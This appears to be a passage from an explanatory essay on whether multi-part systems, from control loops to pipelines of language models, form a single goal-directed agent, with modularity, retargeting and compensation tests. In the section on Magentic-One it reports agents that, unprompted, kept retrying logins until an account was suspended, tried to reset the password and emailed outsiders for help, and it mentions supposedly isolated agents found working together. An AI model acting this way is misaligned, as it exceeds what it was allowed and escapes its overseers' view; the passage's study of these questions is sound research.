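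In the detailed model, the critic works out each firm's expected reward and the actor picks the firm with the higher score. In the coarse model, one agent picks the firm with the higher expected reward. If $s$ is the probability that a firm is on time, and $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the probabilities of a reward for a punctual and a late delivery, both models compare the firms by the same quantity:

$$s\,r_1 + (1-s)\,r_0$$

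Suppose the original drivers are in place and a customer whose yard is full starts paying only for late deliveries. Then $r_1 = 0$ and $r_0 = 1$, so the expected reward is 0.2 for Ash and 0.7 for Birch. Both models predict a move to Birch. The proof assumes that the critic has the correct expected reward for both actions, including the one the actor doesn't take.

The translation covers changes to the action, the state and the reward, but not to the critic. If someone fixes the critic's scores and the probabilities then swap, the detailed model correctly predicts that the actor will stay with Ash, whereas the coarse model predicts a move to Birch. So the coarse graph reliably predicts what the system will do when the world changes, as long as the critic keeps learning, but predicting the effects of tampering with the critic requires the detailed graph.

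A one-agent description can also fail. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent with its own utility function. They compared the prediction errors with those of a baseline that ignored the changes.

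| How each country decides | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises citizens' total utility, with payments that make honest reports worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Adopts the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Lets a randomly chosen citizen decide | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The one-agent model did well for the first two voting systems, but for the random dictator it did worse than the baseline, which ignores the intervention. Part of that failure is probably due to the lottery, since no model could know which citizen would be drawn. Still, the one-agent description is more than a convenient way of speaking, because it can do worse than that baseline.

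Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that supports the engineer's view. Suppose a coarse model is valid and every intervention on it corresponds to at least one on the detailed model. If the detailed mechanisms behind a coarse decision never respond to other mechanisms, and the coarse model doesn't merge different values of that decision's inputs, then the decision's rule never adapts. Under these conditions, coarse-graining cannot turn fixed parts into an agent that responds to its circumstances. But the proof also relies on the coarse model keeping every input those parts use. It therefore doesn't cover the actor that looks up scores, whose rule is fixed but whose scores are missing from the coarse graph.

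### One utility, two agents

Parts can also have the same objective without forming one agent. In an assistance game, a human and a robot share a utility that depends on the human's preferences. Only the human knows these preferences, so the robot has to infer them from her actions. Each makes two decisions, and because all four connect to the same utility, Kenton and colleagues' method identifies a single agent. They acknowledge that this is a mistake.

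They suggest a possible repair, which is to look for circular dependence between decision rules. The best way for the human to signal her wishes depends on how the robot will interpret her, and the best interpretation depends on how she signals. A single agent that remembers what it knew and did can usually avoid such a circle by working backwards from its last decision. But the repair might fail for a forgetful agent. Someone who leaves herself notes in a private code is one person, yet the best way to write them depends on how she will later read them, and vice versa.

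Jørgensen and colleagues suggest another way to tell the cases apart, by asking whether a one-agent model predicts the same behaviour. In their example, two agents each choose between two options, which we can picture as an old and a new code for sending each other messages. Both get 1 if they both use the old code, 2 if they both use the new one, and 0 if their codes differ. One agent controlling both choices would always use the new code. Two agents responding to each other could also settle on the old code, because whoever switched alone would get 0 instead of 1. The one-agent model misses this possibility, so it isn't a valid description of the pair.

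If each agent instead chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt, both pick the new code, and the one-agent model becomes valid. The payoffs are the same in both versions, so whether the pair behaves as one agent depends on how each takes the other's response into account, as well as on their shared objective.

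## A controller with a separately designed estimator

The actor and the critic serve one goal because training adjusts one to the other. A theorem in control engineering shows that two parts can serve one goal without such adjustment. It applies to linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, a standard way of steering a system when the measurements are noisy. A Kalman filter estimates the system's state, and a regulator turns the estimate into a command. Two engineers can design the filter and the regulator separately, and the two parts together will still minimise a single objective, as long as both engineers have the same description of the system.

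Suppose the warehouse has a cold room. In minute $t$ its temperature is $x_t$ degrees above the target, and the controller sends the heating and cooling unit a command $u_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + w_t \qquad y_t = x_t + v_t$$

The noise term $w_t$ covers disturbances such as opening doors, and $y_t$ is the thermometer reading, with error $v_t$. $a$ describes how much of a deviation carries over to the next minute, and $b$ describes how strongly the unit acts on the room. The goal is to minimise the long-run average of $x^2 + ru^2$, which penalises both temperature deviations and energy use, with $r$ as the weight on energy use.

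The filter predicts the temperature from its last estimate and the last command, and then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new reading. The regulator multiplies the estimate by a fixed number:

$$p_{t+1} = a\hat x_t + b u_t \qquad \hat x_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + L\,(y_{t+1} - p_{t+1}) \qquad u_t = -K\hat x_t$$

The filter gain $L$ determines how much weight the thermometer gets, and the regulator gain $K$ how hard the unit works against a deviation.

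### The separation theorem

According to the separation theorem, no rule based on the readings, linear or not, has a lower average cost than the most accurate filter combined with the regulator that would be best if the state were known exactly. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, describe how each gain comes from its own equation. For the cold room, with $W$ and $V$ as the variances of $w_t$ and $v_t$, the equations are:

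$$P = 1 + \frac{a^2 r P}{r + b^2 P} \qquad K = \frac{abP}{r + b^2P}$$

$$S = W + \frac{a^2 V S}{S + V} \qquad L = \frac{S}{S + V}$$

The noise variances don't appear in the equations for $K$, and the price of energy doesn't appear in those for $L$.

Baltieri and Buckley (2018), in *The modularity of action and perception revisited*, list five conditions for the theorem:

- The system and its measurements are linear.
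- The noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve.
- The designers know the noise variances.
- The cost is quadratic.
- The filter knows every input to the system, including the regulator's commands.

Georgiou and Lindquist relax the second condition for some kinds of noise, but the estimate then has to come from something more general than a Kalman filter.

To see why separate design works, let $e_t = x_t - \hat x_t$ be the error in the estimate. For any rule that keeps the temperature stable, the average cost is

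$$PW + (r + b^2P)\left(E[(u_t + K\hat x_t)^2] + K^2E[e_t^2]\right)$$

Choosing $u_t = -K\hat x_t$ makes the first expectation zero. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that the regulator can't affect the second, because the command enters both the system and the filter's prediction and so cancels out of the error. The filter should therefore make the error as small as possible, and the regulator should treat the estimate as the true temperature. Georgiou and Lindquist report that early proofs often simply assumed that the error doesn't depend on the control. This needs a careful argument in continuous time, since a nonlinear rule might conceivably extract more information from the readings. The problem doesn't arise in discrete time, which the cold room example uses.

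### Which changes affect which part

In the first row of the table, $a$, $b$, $r$ and both noise variances are 1. Each of the other rows differs from the first by one change.

| Situation | Best filter gain | Best regulator gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Thermometer noise variance rises to 4 | 0.390 | 0.618 |
| Price of energy rises to 4 | 0.618 | 0.390 |
| Room changes so that $a = 1.2$ | 0.661 | 0.794 |

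If the thermometer gets noisier, only the filter's designer needs to know, and if energy gets more expensive, only the regulator's designer does. The last row might describe a room full of ripening fruit, which gives off more heat as it gets warmer. Both designers need to know about that because $a$ appears in both sets of equations. The two designs are therefore independent under some changes in the world but not others.

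The system as a whole trades deviation against energy use. When the price of energy rises to 4, the average squared command falls from 0.447 to 0.243, and the average squared deviation rises from 1.79 to 2.21. But the system never has to trade the filter's work against the regulator's, because a more accurate estimate never interferes with a better command. The theorem guarantees that no other controller would achieve a lower cost, so a trade-off between the parts could not improve the system, and its absence is not a reason to deny that the system has a single goal.

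People's movements show a similar pattern. In *Dissociable Effects of Urgency and Evidence Accumulation during Reaching*, Hoffmann and Crevecoeur (2024) had 32 adults reach for a target 20 cm away while a robot handle pushed their hand sideways. Partway through, they briefly saw a dot or a cloud of dots marking their hand's position, sometimes shifted by 2 cm. They relied less on vision when the cloud was more spread out, as a Kalman filter would. When they had to move fast, they also briefly responded more strongly to what they saw, which the researchers explain in their model by a higher control gain.

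This is only indirect evidence of two separate parts, because the model assumes, as a first approximation, that the noise doesn't depend on the command. If stronger commands are noisier, the two gains depend on each other. Baltieri and Buckley doubt that the theorem describes brains. They argue that a system can approximately meet the first four conditions, whereas a copy of the motor command either reaches the estimator or doesn't. That distinction seems too strict, since a copy can be more or less accurate. But a person reaching for a target clearly has a goal, whichever account of the brain is right.

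### Replacing a good part with a bad one

The controller passes the modularity test. If the engineer installs a regulator with a gain of 0.3, the filter receives different commands but processes them by the same rule. If she installs a different filter, the regulator still multiplies the estimate it receives by $-0.618$.

She could reply that the gains are fixed, so neither part could respond to the swap. Suppose, then, that somebody retunes the remaining part after each swap to minimise the total cost. A sluggish filter with a gain of 0.3 raises the average cost from the original pair's 2.24 to 2.76. Raising the regulator gain to about 1.17 reduces it to 2.39, because the stronger response compensates for the filter's underestimates of sudden deviations. If the regulator's gain is fixed at 0.3 instead, raising the filter gain to about 1.17 also reduces the cost from 2.76 to 2.39. This more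 than doubles the average squared error of the estimates, but the inflated estimates make the weak regulator respond more strongly.

A system that retuned its parts in this way would fail the modularity test, as the engineer's second premise predicts. In the theorem, one designer aims only for accurate estimates, and the other assumes that the estimates are perfect. If they redid their designs after every swap, each would get the same gains as before, so their system would pass. It wouldn't compensate for a bad part, but until somebody installed one, no controller could perform better.

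### Shocks and new targets

Neither part alone keeps the room at its target. The filter doesn't heat or cool anything, and the regulator only multiplies the number it receives. Together they correct disturbances that neither designer foresaw. If a delivery of warm goods raises the temperature by 10 degrees, the average deviation over the next four minutes falls to 6.18, 3.26, 1.59 and 0.74 degrees.

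The room's temperature also moves to a new target if somebody changes the set point, which the regulator subtracts from the estimate. If the new target is 10 degrees higher, the temperature is 3.82, 1.46, 0.56 and 0.21 degrees away from it after one, two, three and four minutes. This is faster than the recovery from the shock because the filter receives a copy of the command and can predict its effect. Changing the set point is a small example of the retargeting test, in which someone changes a goal in one place and checks whether all the parts' outputs shift to serve it.

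Much of this doesn't depend on the filter. A regulator connected directly to the thermometer would also bring the room back to its target, at an average cost of 2.62, compared with 2.24 with the filter. The filter matters more when the thermometer is noisier. With a noise variance of 4, the average cost is 5.62 without the filter and 3.18 with it.

*Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) examines what happens when a controller and its separately designed estimator have no model of an external force. In the cold room, for example, a door left ajar might add one degree every minute. The filter treats each rise as new noise, and the temperature settles 2.24 degrees above the target.

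### Reversing the actuator

Suppose an electrician wires the unit backwards, so that a command to cool the room heats it. Now $b = -1$, but the gains stay the same. With perfect measurement, the controller used to multiply any deviation by $1 - 0.618 = 0.382$ each minute, but now it multiplies it by 1.618. In the model, a deviation of one degree therefore grows to 123 degrees in ten minutes. With the filter, the deviation still grows, by a factor of about 1.43 a minute. The filter still predicts the effect of each command using the old sign, so its estimation error now depends on the commands.

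A controller that keeps re-estimating $b$ recovers. Suppose there is no noise and the room is 10 degrees too warm. The controller sends a command of $-6.18$, which should reduce the deviation to 3.82, but the deviation rises to 16.18. Since a command of $-6.18$ produced a rise of 6.18, the controller infers that $b = -1$ and recalculates its gain as $-0.618$. The deviation then falls to 6.18, 2.36 and 0.90. With noise, the controller would need more than one observation to be confident of the sign of $b$.

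Controllers can even manage this without estimating $b$. The control theorist Morse conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller could stabilise every system of a certain class if it didn't know which way its commands worked, and *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020) recounts how Nussbaum proved him wrong. *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback* (2025) gives a version for a single variable in continuous time:

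$$u = N(g)\,x \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = x^2 \qquad N(g) = g \sin\sqrt{g}$$

While $x$ is away from zero, $g$ keeps growing, and $N(g)$ swings between positive and negative values of increasing size. The controller therefore tries both directions, with growing force, until one works. *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (2022) notes the drawback that the system moves away from its intended path whenever the direction is wrong.

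### Whose goal is it?

Like the thermostat with the altered heater, the frozen controller doesn't adapt to its reversed wiring, so Kenton and colleagues would count it as an agent only together with the process that created it.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) go further and treat the goal as something an observer or designer supplies, not as a physical property of any regulator. They define regulation by a "good set" of states in which the system should stay. A different observer could choose a different set and so attribute a different goal to the same device.

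Still, once somebody has chosen a good set, whether the system stays in it is a matter of fact. For example, the set could be all temperatures within five degrees of the target. With perfect measurement and no noise, a room with the original wiring stays in the set from any starting point inside it, while a room with the reversed wiring stays only if it starts exactly on target. The frozen controller is therefore directed at the target in a limited sense, because it can correct for shocks and new set points but not for a change in what its commands do.

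An engineer who requires more than this from a goal can dismiss the frozen controller as a counterexample. The adaptive controller is harder to dismiss because it passes the changed-consequences test. It can also pass the modularity test. If the regulator's rule is "calculate the gain from the current estimate of $b$", and the engineer lists that estimate as an input, replacing the filter doesn't change the rule. The adaptation happens in the inputs, as it does with the actor that looks up its scores.

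But the theorem no longer guarantees that this design is optimal. The estimator learns nothing about $b$ when the command is zero, so it may be worth sending a nonzero command just to improve the estimate. The best command then depends on how uncertain the estimate is. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) proves that separate design can be suboptimal in a related case, where the measurements depend on the product of the state and the command.

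### Two controllers that cannot share what they know

Separate design can also fail when every part of the system has the same cost and knows how everything works. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, pointed out that the known results about linear rules assumed a single controller with perfect memory. He then described a problem with two controllers. In cold-room terms, the first knows the starting deviation $x_0$ exactly but pays for every adjustment $u_1$. The second makes its adjustment $u_2$ for free, but sees the result of the first one's work only through a thermometer with a noise variance of 1. Both aim to minimise

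$$E\left[k^2u_1^2 + (x_0 + u_1 - u_2)^2\right]$$

In the standard benchmark, $k = 0.2$ and $x_0$ is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5. The best pair of linear rules has a cost of 0.96. Witsenhausen instead had the first controller move every positive deviation to 5 and every negative one to $-5$. The second controller then has to distinguish only two temperatures, 10 degrees apart, and it almost never confuses them because its thermometer is typically wrong by about one degree. This lowers the cost to 0.404. Later researchers refined the idea, and *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2012) reached 0.167, the lowest cost known at that time.

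The first controller's adjustment changes the temperature and also sends the second controller a message. The LQG system doesn't need such messages, because the filter receives every command and the regulator receives the filter's estimate.

Nonlinear rules beat linear ones in many cases besides the benchmark. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026, preprint) derives exactly when linear rules are best. If the standard deviation of $x_0$ is at most 0.5, they are best for every positive $k$. If it is 5, they are best only when $k$ is at least about 1.98, nearly ten times the benchmark value. Even when linear rules are best, the designers of the two controllers can't work separately, because if the first controller shrinks $x_0$ to $\alpha x_0$, the second should multiply its reading by a number that depends on $\alpha$.

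Sharing information can remove the difficulty. Lu and Li cite Ho and Chu's result that linear rules are best in such problems if the information is partially nested, which roughly means that each controller also knows what was known to the controllers whose actions affect its readings. But Grover and Sahai (2010) argue in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* that the core difficulty remains when the two controllers can also communicate over an external channel.

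Adaptive controllers in Witsenhausen's problem would behave as the engineer's second premise implies. If the first controller switched from the best linear rule to the step rule, the second would do best to choose a value close to 5 or $-5$ instead of multiplying its reading by a constant. But replacing one part at a time can hide how much the parts depend on each other. Witsenhausen proved that if either controller keeps its rule from the best linear pair, the other can't improve on its own. Changing both together, however, reduces the cost from 0.96 to 0.404.

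## A pipeline of language models working to one goal

Witsenhausen's two controllers shared an objective because he wrote it into the problem. Giving separate parts a common goal is much easier with language models, which can follow written instructions. An engineer can put the same sentence into each part's instructions.

Suppose the engineer uses a pipeline of four language models to restock the warehouse. A planner sets how often to order, a buyer picks a supplier, a shipper books vans, and a checker approves or rejects the plan. Each receives the goal $g$ as a line of text, along with any messages from earlier in the pipeline.

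| Module | Rule if $g$ is "spend as little as possible" | Rule if $g$ is "restock as fast as possible" |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | one order a week | one order a day |
| Buyer | the cheapest supplier | the nearest supplier |
| Shipper | one van per 20 crates | one van per 10 crates |
| Checker | reject the plan if a cheaper one exists | reject the plan if a faster one exists |

### Why swapping modules cannot reveal the goal

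If $x_i$ is the output of module $i$ and $pa_i$ the messages it receives from other modules, the pipeline's behaviour under a given goal is

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid g) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid pa_i, g)$$

When the engineer replaces module $k$, only one factor changes:

$$P_{do(f_k \to \tilde f_k)}(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid g) = \tilde P(x_k \mid pa_k, g) \prod_{j \neq k} P(x_j \mid pa_j, g)$$

Suppose the goal is low spending and she installs a buyer that picks suppliers alphabetically. The shipper still books one van per 20 crates, and the checker still rejects any plan that isn't the cheapest. The pipeline passes all 12 comparisons in the modularity test, and it would pass them all again if she repeated the test with the other goal. But every rule in the table depends on $g$, as she would see if she compared the two columns.

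A test that keeps the goal at one value $g_0$ can't detect the common goal. At that value, $P(x_j \mid pa_j, g_0)$ is a rule for turning messages into an output. Four ordinary programs with the same rules coded in would give the same results after every swap. The pipeline with a common goal is exactly as likely to pass as the four programs, so a pass gives the engineer no reason to favour either description.

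In a mechanised graph, an arrow would run from $g$ to each module's mechanism, with no arrows between the modules. The modules satisfy the influence condition with respect to each other but violate the information condition, because anyone who learned that the buyer always picks the nearest supplier could guess that the shipper doesn't wait to fill its vans.

Old records might also reveal the common goal if it has varied. Suppose half of past orders had the speed goal and half had the cost goal. The buyer chose the nearest supplier for 90% of the speed orders and 10% of the cost orders, and the shipper sent half-empty vans in the same proportions, without seeing the buyer's choice. Each choice then occurs in half of all orders, so if the two were unrelated, they would occur together in 25% of orders. They occur together in 41%, the average of $0.9^2$ and $0.1^2$. Among the speed orders alone,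 they occur together in 81%, as expected if the two choices are independent given the goal.

The engineer might instead give the goal only to the planner, which then sends instructions to the others:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid g) = P(x_1 \mid g) \prod_{i \geq 2} P(x_i \mid pa_i)$$

In this version, only the planner's rule depends on $g$. The buyer's rule might be "follow the planner's instructions", whatever the goal is. To find the common goal, the engineer would have to vary $g$ and look at the modules' outputs as well as their rules.

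A shared instruction doesn't guarantee a single goal. The system must also weigh savings in one part against losses in another. If the buyer model minimises only its own spending, it may choose a distant supplier whose crates are £100 cheaper but cost £150 more to collect. Both models would then be following the instruction to spend little, but the warehouse would lose £50. A planner or checker that added up the two costs could prevent this.

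### How separate the modules are in practice

The factorisation assumes that a module receives nothing from the others except the listed messages. This is doubtful in many systems, because their "modules" are passages of instructions in a single language model's context window (the text it processes together). A heading between two passages doesn't stop one from affecting how the model applies the other.

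Lin and Liu (2026), in *Instruction Bleed*, define a measure of this interference. They edit one module in a way that should not affect a second, then measure the average shift in the second module's scores on the same inputs. They count the edit as leaking if the 95% confidence interval for this shift excludes zero. They tried the measure on a system that uses the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate how well a candidate's CV matches a job, on a scale from 1 to 5. They ran four versions of the system's instructions three times on each of 12 job descriptions, for a total of 144 trials.

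| Version of the instructions | Mean score | Shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As shipped | 2.72 | – | – |
| With an unrelated 200-line module for judging recipes | 2.69 | −0.03 | −0.19 to 0.11 |
| With one irrelevant entry in a shared rules file | 2.89 | +0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| With different formatting but the same meaning | 2.64 | −0.08 | −0.25 to 0.08 |

Only the irrelevant entry had a detectable effect. It raised the score for eight of the 12 jobs, by 0.63 standard deviations on average, but didn't change any recommendation, so a tester who checked only the recommendations would have missed the effect.

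This is weak evidence of leakage. With 12 jobs, an effect of 0.63 gives a t-statistic of $0.63\sqrt{12} \approx 2.18$, just short of the 2.20 an ordinary test requires at the 5% level, even before allowing for the three comparisons. Lin and Liu chose the CV score as their main measure because it depends most directly on the table they added the entry to. The table therefore looks like an input to the scoring module, and changing a module's input doesn't change its mechanism. They describe the study as a proof of concept on one model and one system.

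Even clear leakage wouldn't suggest a common goal. An irrelevant entry that slightly raises a score doesn't help the system achieve anything, so the system would fail the modularity test without having a goal, as the toaster does.

Giving each model its own context window removes this route for interference, but their isolation still needs to be measured. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had found supposedly isolated agents working together. Testing every pair soon becomes impractical. Lin and Liu mention an agent framework with more than 10,000 user-contributed modules, which make over 50 million pairs, and suggest testing a sample weighted towards the pairs most likely to interact.

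### Modules that exist in name only

A module can also pass because it does nothing. *Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited an open-source agent system whose documentation lists 25 modules with names such as "theory of mind" and "global workspace", tracing the code to see whether each module's result affected anything. In 18 modules, the result never reached any output. Four more only decorated the output, for example by adding a prefix to the text. None of the 25 influenced what the system did next.

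They then set 61 criteria before running 12 interventions, 11 on this system and one on a second system. The results confirmed 53 criteria, falsified five, partly settled two and were ambiguous on one. Most of the criteria predicted that a module would fail in a particular way, so a confirmation usually means the module failed in that way. For example, the global workspace is supposed to combine the contents of other modules, but 200 different sets of contents all gave the same score of 0.3867.

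Replacing an idle module would leave every other mechanism unchanged, so a system made mostly of idle modules would pass the modularity test almost perfectly. The result would not show how working parts relate to each other. Before running the test, the engineer should change each module's output directly and check that the system's final output changes for at least some inputs.

One idle module would still fail. Whenever the "holographic memory" module stores something, it resets a random number generator that the whole program uses. In one test, this changed an unrelated module's output from 0.32 to 0.54, even though neither module used the other's output.

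Chen and colleagues also repaired two modules to check that their audit could distinguish a disconnected mechanism from an absent one. A planning module had solved 2.8% of its 36 test tasks, and after two rounds of repairs it solved all of them. Reconnecting part of a controller reduced its error by 52%, though on a task chosen to suit it. The audit doesn't show how common idle modules are, because it covers only one system and one module of another. Language models traced the code, and nobody measured how reliably, although none of the interventions contradicted their verdicts.

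### Changing the goal in one place

The natural remedy for a test that never varies the goal is to vary it, which is what the retargeting test does. For the restocking pipeline, the engineer would proceed as follows:

1. Choose a new goal, and write down what each module's output should look like if it serves that goal.
2. Change the text of $g$ at its source and nowhere else.
3. Compare every module's output with the prediction.
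4. As a control, restore the old goal in different words and check that the outputs return to what they were.
5. Set the new goal again, put an obstacle in its way, and see whether the pipeline finds another route.

She needs to write the predictions first because the models' outputs can all change together without a change of goal. If she told all four models to answer in French, for example, their outputs would change but the warehouse would run as before. A goal chosen afterwards can also fit any behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that every variable counts as an agent if its utility function can be constant, since every choice then maximises it. They call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour also differs between at least two situations.

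The rewording matters because language models can be sensitive to phrasing. Lin and Liu cite earlier work in which formatting changes that preserved meaning shifted a single model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. If rewording the old goal changes the outputs as much as replacing it does, the comparison gives the engineer no evidence about goals.

Suppose she changes the instruction from low cost to speed. The planner, buyer and shipper all switch to the rules in the right-hand column of the table, but the checker has a cost limit in its code and rejects every plan they produce. The pipeline doesn't have a single goal under the new instruction. The ordinary modularity test would not detect this, because the checker's rule is as independent of the other models' rules as it was before.

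The obstacle shows whether the pipeline is pursuing a goal or following steps that once served it. If the nearest supplier closes, a pipeline that aims for speed should switch to the next nearest. A pipeline that has only learned to name that supplier when it reads the word "fast" will keep naming it.

Developers run something close to this test whenever they try a general-purpose system on a benchmark. *Magentic-One* (2024) describes a system in which an orchestrator plans the work and instructs four other agents: a web browser, a file reader, a coder and a terminal that runs code. One task is to find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. Another is to find which supermarkets near a Chicago park sell a ready-to-eat salad for under $15. The five agents stay the same, apart from some set-up for each benchmark, and the task text gives them a new goal.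 With the 2024 model GPT-4o, the system correctly answered about 32% of the test questions in GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that take several steps. GAIA scores only the final answer, so the result doesn't establish whether each agent's work shifted to serve the new task.

The orchestrator also counts how often the work stalls or repeats itself. Once the count exceeds a limit, it reviews what went wrong and writes a new plan. During development, a configuration error stopped the agents from logging in to a website. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, and then tried to reset the password. In a few other cases, they tried to recruit people to help, for instance by emailing a textbook's authors. Nobody had specified these steps, and each served the task the agents had at the time.

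The most common problem in the system's logs was that it repeated actions that had already failed, such as the same unsuccessful web search. This is weaker evidence of a goal than trying a different method after a failure would be.

### Removing an agent

*Magentic-One* also reports how the system performed on a separate set of GAIA questions with parts removed or replaced. Performance fell by 21% without the agents that write and run code, by 39% without the file reader, and by 31% when the orchestrator was replaced with a simple one that only chose which agent should act next.

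The logs contain several cases in which the remaining agents worked around a missing one. With no agent to run a program, the file reader read the code and worked out what it would print. When the file reader was missing, the others looked for an online PDF viewer. The compensation test is meant to detect this kind of adjustment, in which one part is removed or hindered and the others change their work so that the system reaches the same outcome. The compensation was at best partial, since performance still fell overall, and the researchers described examples without counting them.

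The same system is modular by design, so its developers can add or remove an agent without changing the others' instructions. The remaining agents can still compensate for a missing one because the conversation so far is one of their inputs. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) calls this contextual adaptation, in which a language model adjusts its responses to the conversation without any change to its internal parameters. The actor that looks up the critic's scores adapted in the same way. A pipeline of fixed language models can therefore compensate for a lost part and still pass the modularity test, as long as the investigator lists the conversation as an input.

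A small loss of performance after a part is removed doesn't by itself show that the other parts compensated. *ORCH* (2026) describes a system in which three language models analyse a multiple-choice question and a further step merges their analyses. On a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, it answered 73.3% of questions correctly with three models and 70.0% after the researchers removed one. The best single model scored 56.0%. The researchers attribute this to genuine cooperation. But the two remaining models may have produced the same analyses as before, and these may have overlapped enough with the third model's that losing it did little harm. To tell overlap from compensation, an investigator has to compare what the remaining parts do before and after the removal. If performance doesn't fall at all, the removed part may have been idle.

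### Groups that cannot talk to each other

A common goal doesn't ensure that the parts coordinate. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) studied this with a guessing game. Ten language models each name a whole number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The models don't see each other's guesses or know how many players there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

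Suppose the target is 100 and ten players each guess 12, for a total of 120. If they all respond to "too high" by going down 4, the total drops to 80. If they all then go up 4, it returns to 120, and they can repeat this forever. If only five of them go down from 12 to 8, the total is exactly 100. The players have to behave differently from each other to reach their shared goal.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. One set gave only the rules. Another also gave each player a persona, with an occupation and personality traits. The remaining set added an instruction to think about what the other players might do. The main measure compares how well the whole group and its members predict the next round:

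$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

Here $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, $X_{k,t}$ is player $k$'s guess relative to an equal share of the target, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive $S$ means the group's error predicts its next error better than the sum of the players' separate contributions does.

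After corrections for bias, $S$ tended to be positive under all three sets of instructions. Only about 3.5% of groups individually passed a 5% significance test, no more than chance would produce, so the evidence comes from pooling the groups. That evidence was weakest for groups instructed to think about others. Yet those were the only groups in which three players' guesses reliably predicted the group's next error, which Riedl interprets as stable coordination. One likely reason for this mismatch is that the formula for $S$ subtracts a piece of information once for every player whose guess carries it, which lowers $S$ for groups whose members are well aligned.

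Success rates didn't differ significantly between the three sets of instructions. Across groups, neither shared information nor complementary information predicted success on its own, but the two together did ($p = 0.014$). Riedl cautions that these results come from one game, and that the information measures are hard to estimate from short records.

All 600 groups would pass the modularity test, because each player's rule takes the feedback as input and would stay the same if somebody replaced another player. The groups also had the same goal. They differed in how their members worked together, which the test would not measure, since it only replaces one player at a time and records the others' rules.

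Could a measure like $S$ take over from the modularity test? Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task, meaning information that is available only from the parts together. They divide what two sources reveal about a target into four amounts:

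$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = \text{redundant} + \text{unique}_1 + \text{unique}_2 + \text{synergistic}$$

If $Y$ records whether two fair coins match, neither coin alone reveals anything about $Y$, but together they determine it. The coins therefore carry one bit of synergistic information about $Y$, though they have no goal. Now suppose the buyer and the shipper obey $g$ perfectly and the two goals are equally likely. Either output alone reveals which goal the engineer set, so the whole bit is redundant and there is no synergy, even though both are following the same goal. Synergy may be a good sign of division of labour, but it doesn't measure whether the parts serve one objective. Riedl also notes that structures of this kind arise in simple systems, such as models of contagion.

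Language models that can talk to each other may make different choices as a group than they would alone. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), models discussed moral dilemmas in groups of three, and the groups leaned further towards the greatest total benefit than single models did. The researchers warn that aligning each model separately won't guarantee that the group's decisions are aligned. To find out what goal a pipeline's choices serve, an investigator therefore has to test the assembled pipeline as well as its modules.

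### The user's goal

One objection is that none of this matters because the goal belongs to the user. On this view, the pipeline is an elaborate tool for getting the full shelves the engineer wants. She wrote $g$ and can delete it.

The strength of this reply depends on how much of the pursuit she does herself. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) classifies AI systems by who or what controls them, where control includes setting goals, choosing tools, recovering from errors and deciding when to stop. Bounded services leave most control with people, and the paper puts Drexler's comprehensive AI services in this group. Cartesian agents combine a trained model with ordinary software that runs its tools and manages its memory. Integrated agents have learned to handle most of the control themselves. The three designs would respond differently if the nearest supplier closed.

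| Design | What happens when the nearest supplier closes |
|---|---|
| Bounded service | The engineer reads the model's report and decides what to ask next |
| Cartesian agent | The surrounding software registers a failed order and asks the model for another plan |
| Integrated agent | The model changes supplier, as it learned to do in training |

The tool description fits the bounded service well, because nobody would respond to the closure if the engineer went on holiday. It fits a Cartesian agent less well, because the pipeline would keep looking for fast deliveries while she was away. Miehling and colleagues make a similar distinction between autonomy in means and autonomy in ends. Their definition of functional agency requires a system to act towards an objective, represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. It doesn't require the system to choose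 the objective.

Whether a system has a single goal doesn't depend on who chose the objective. A taxi passenger picks the destination, but if a road is closed, the driver finds another way without asking, and it would be odd to deny that he is trying to get there. The driver also has his own reasons for accepting the fare, while the pipeline may have nothing comparable. That difference may matter a great deal for responsibility.

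The objection does show how to interpret the retargeting test. If editing one sentence completely redirects the pipeline, the pipeline has a common goal that the engineer controls. If it doesn't, the pipeline may have no common goal, or it may have one that the sentence doesn't specify. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that goals outside the sentence will become more common, because developers increasingly train models on the results of the models' own actions, which moves control from the surrounding software into the models.

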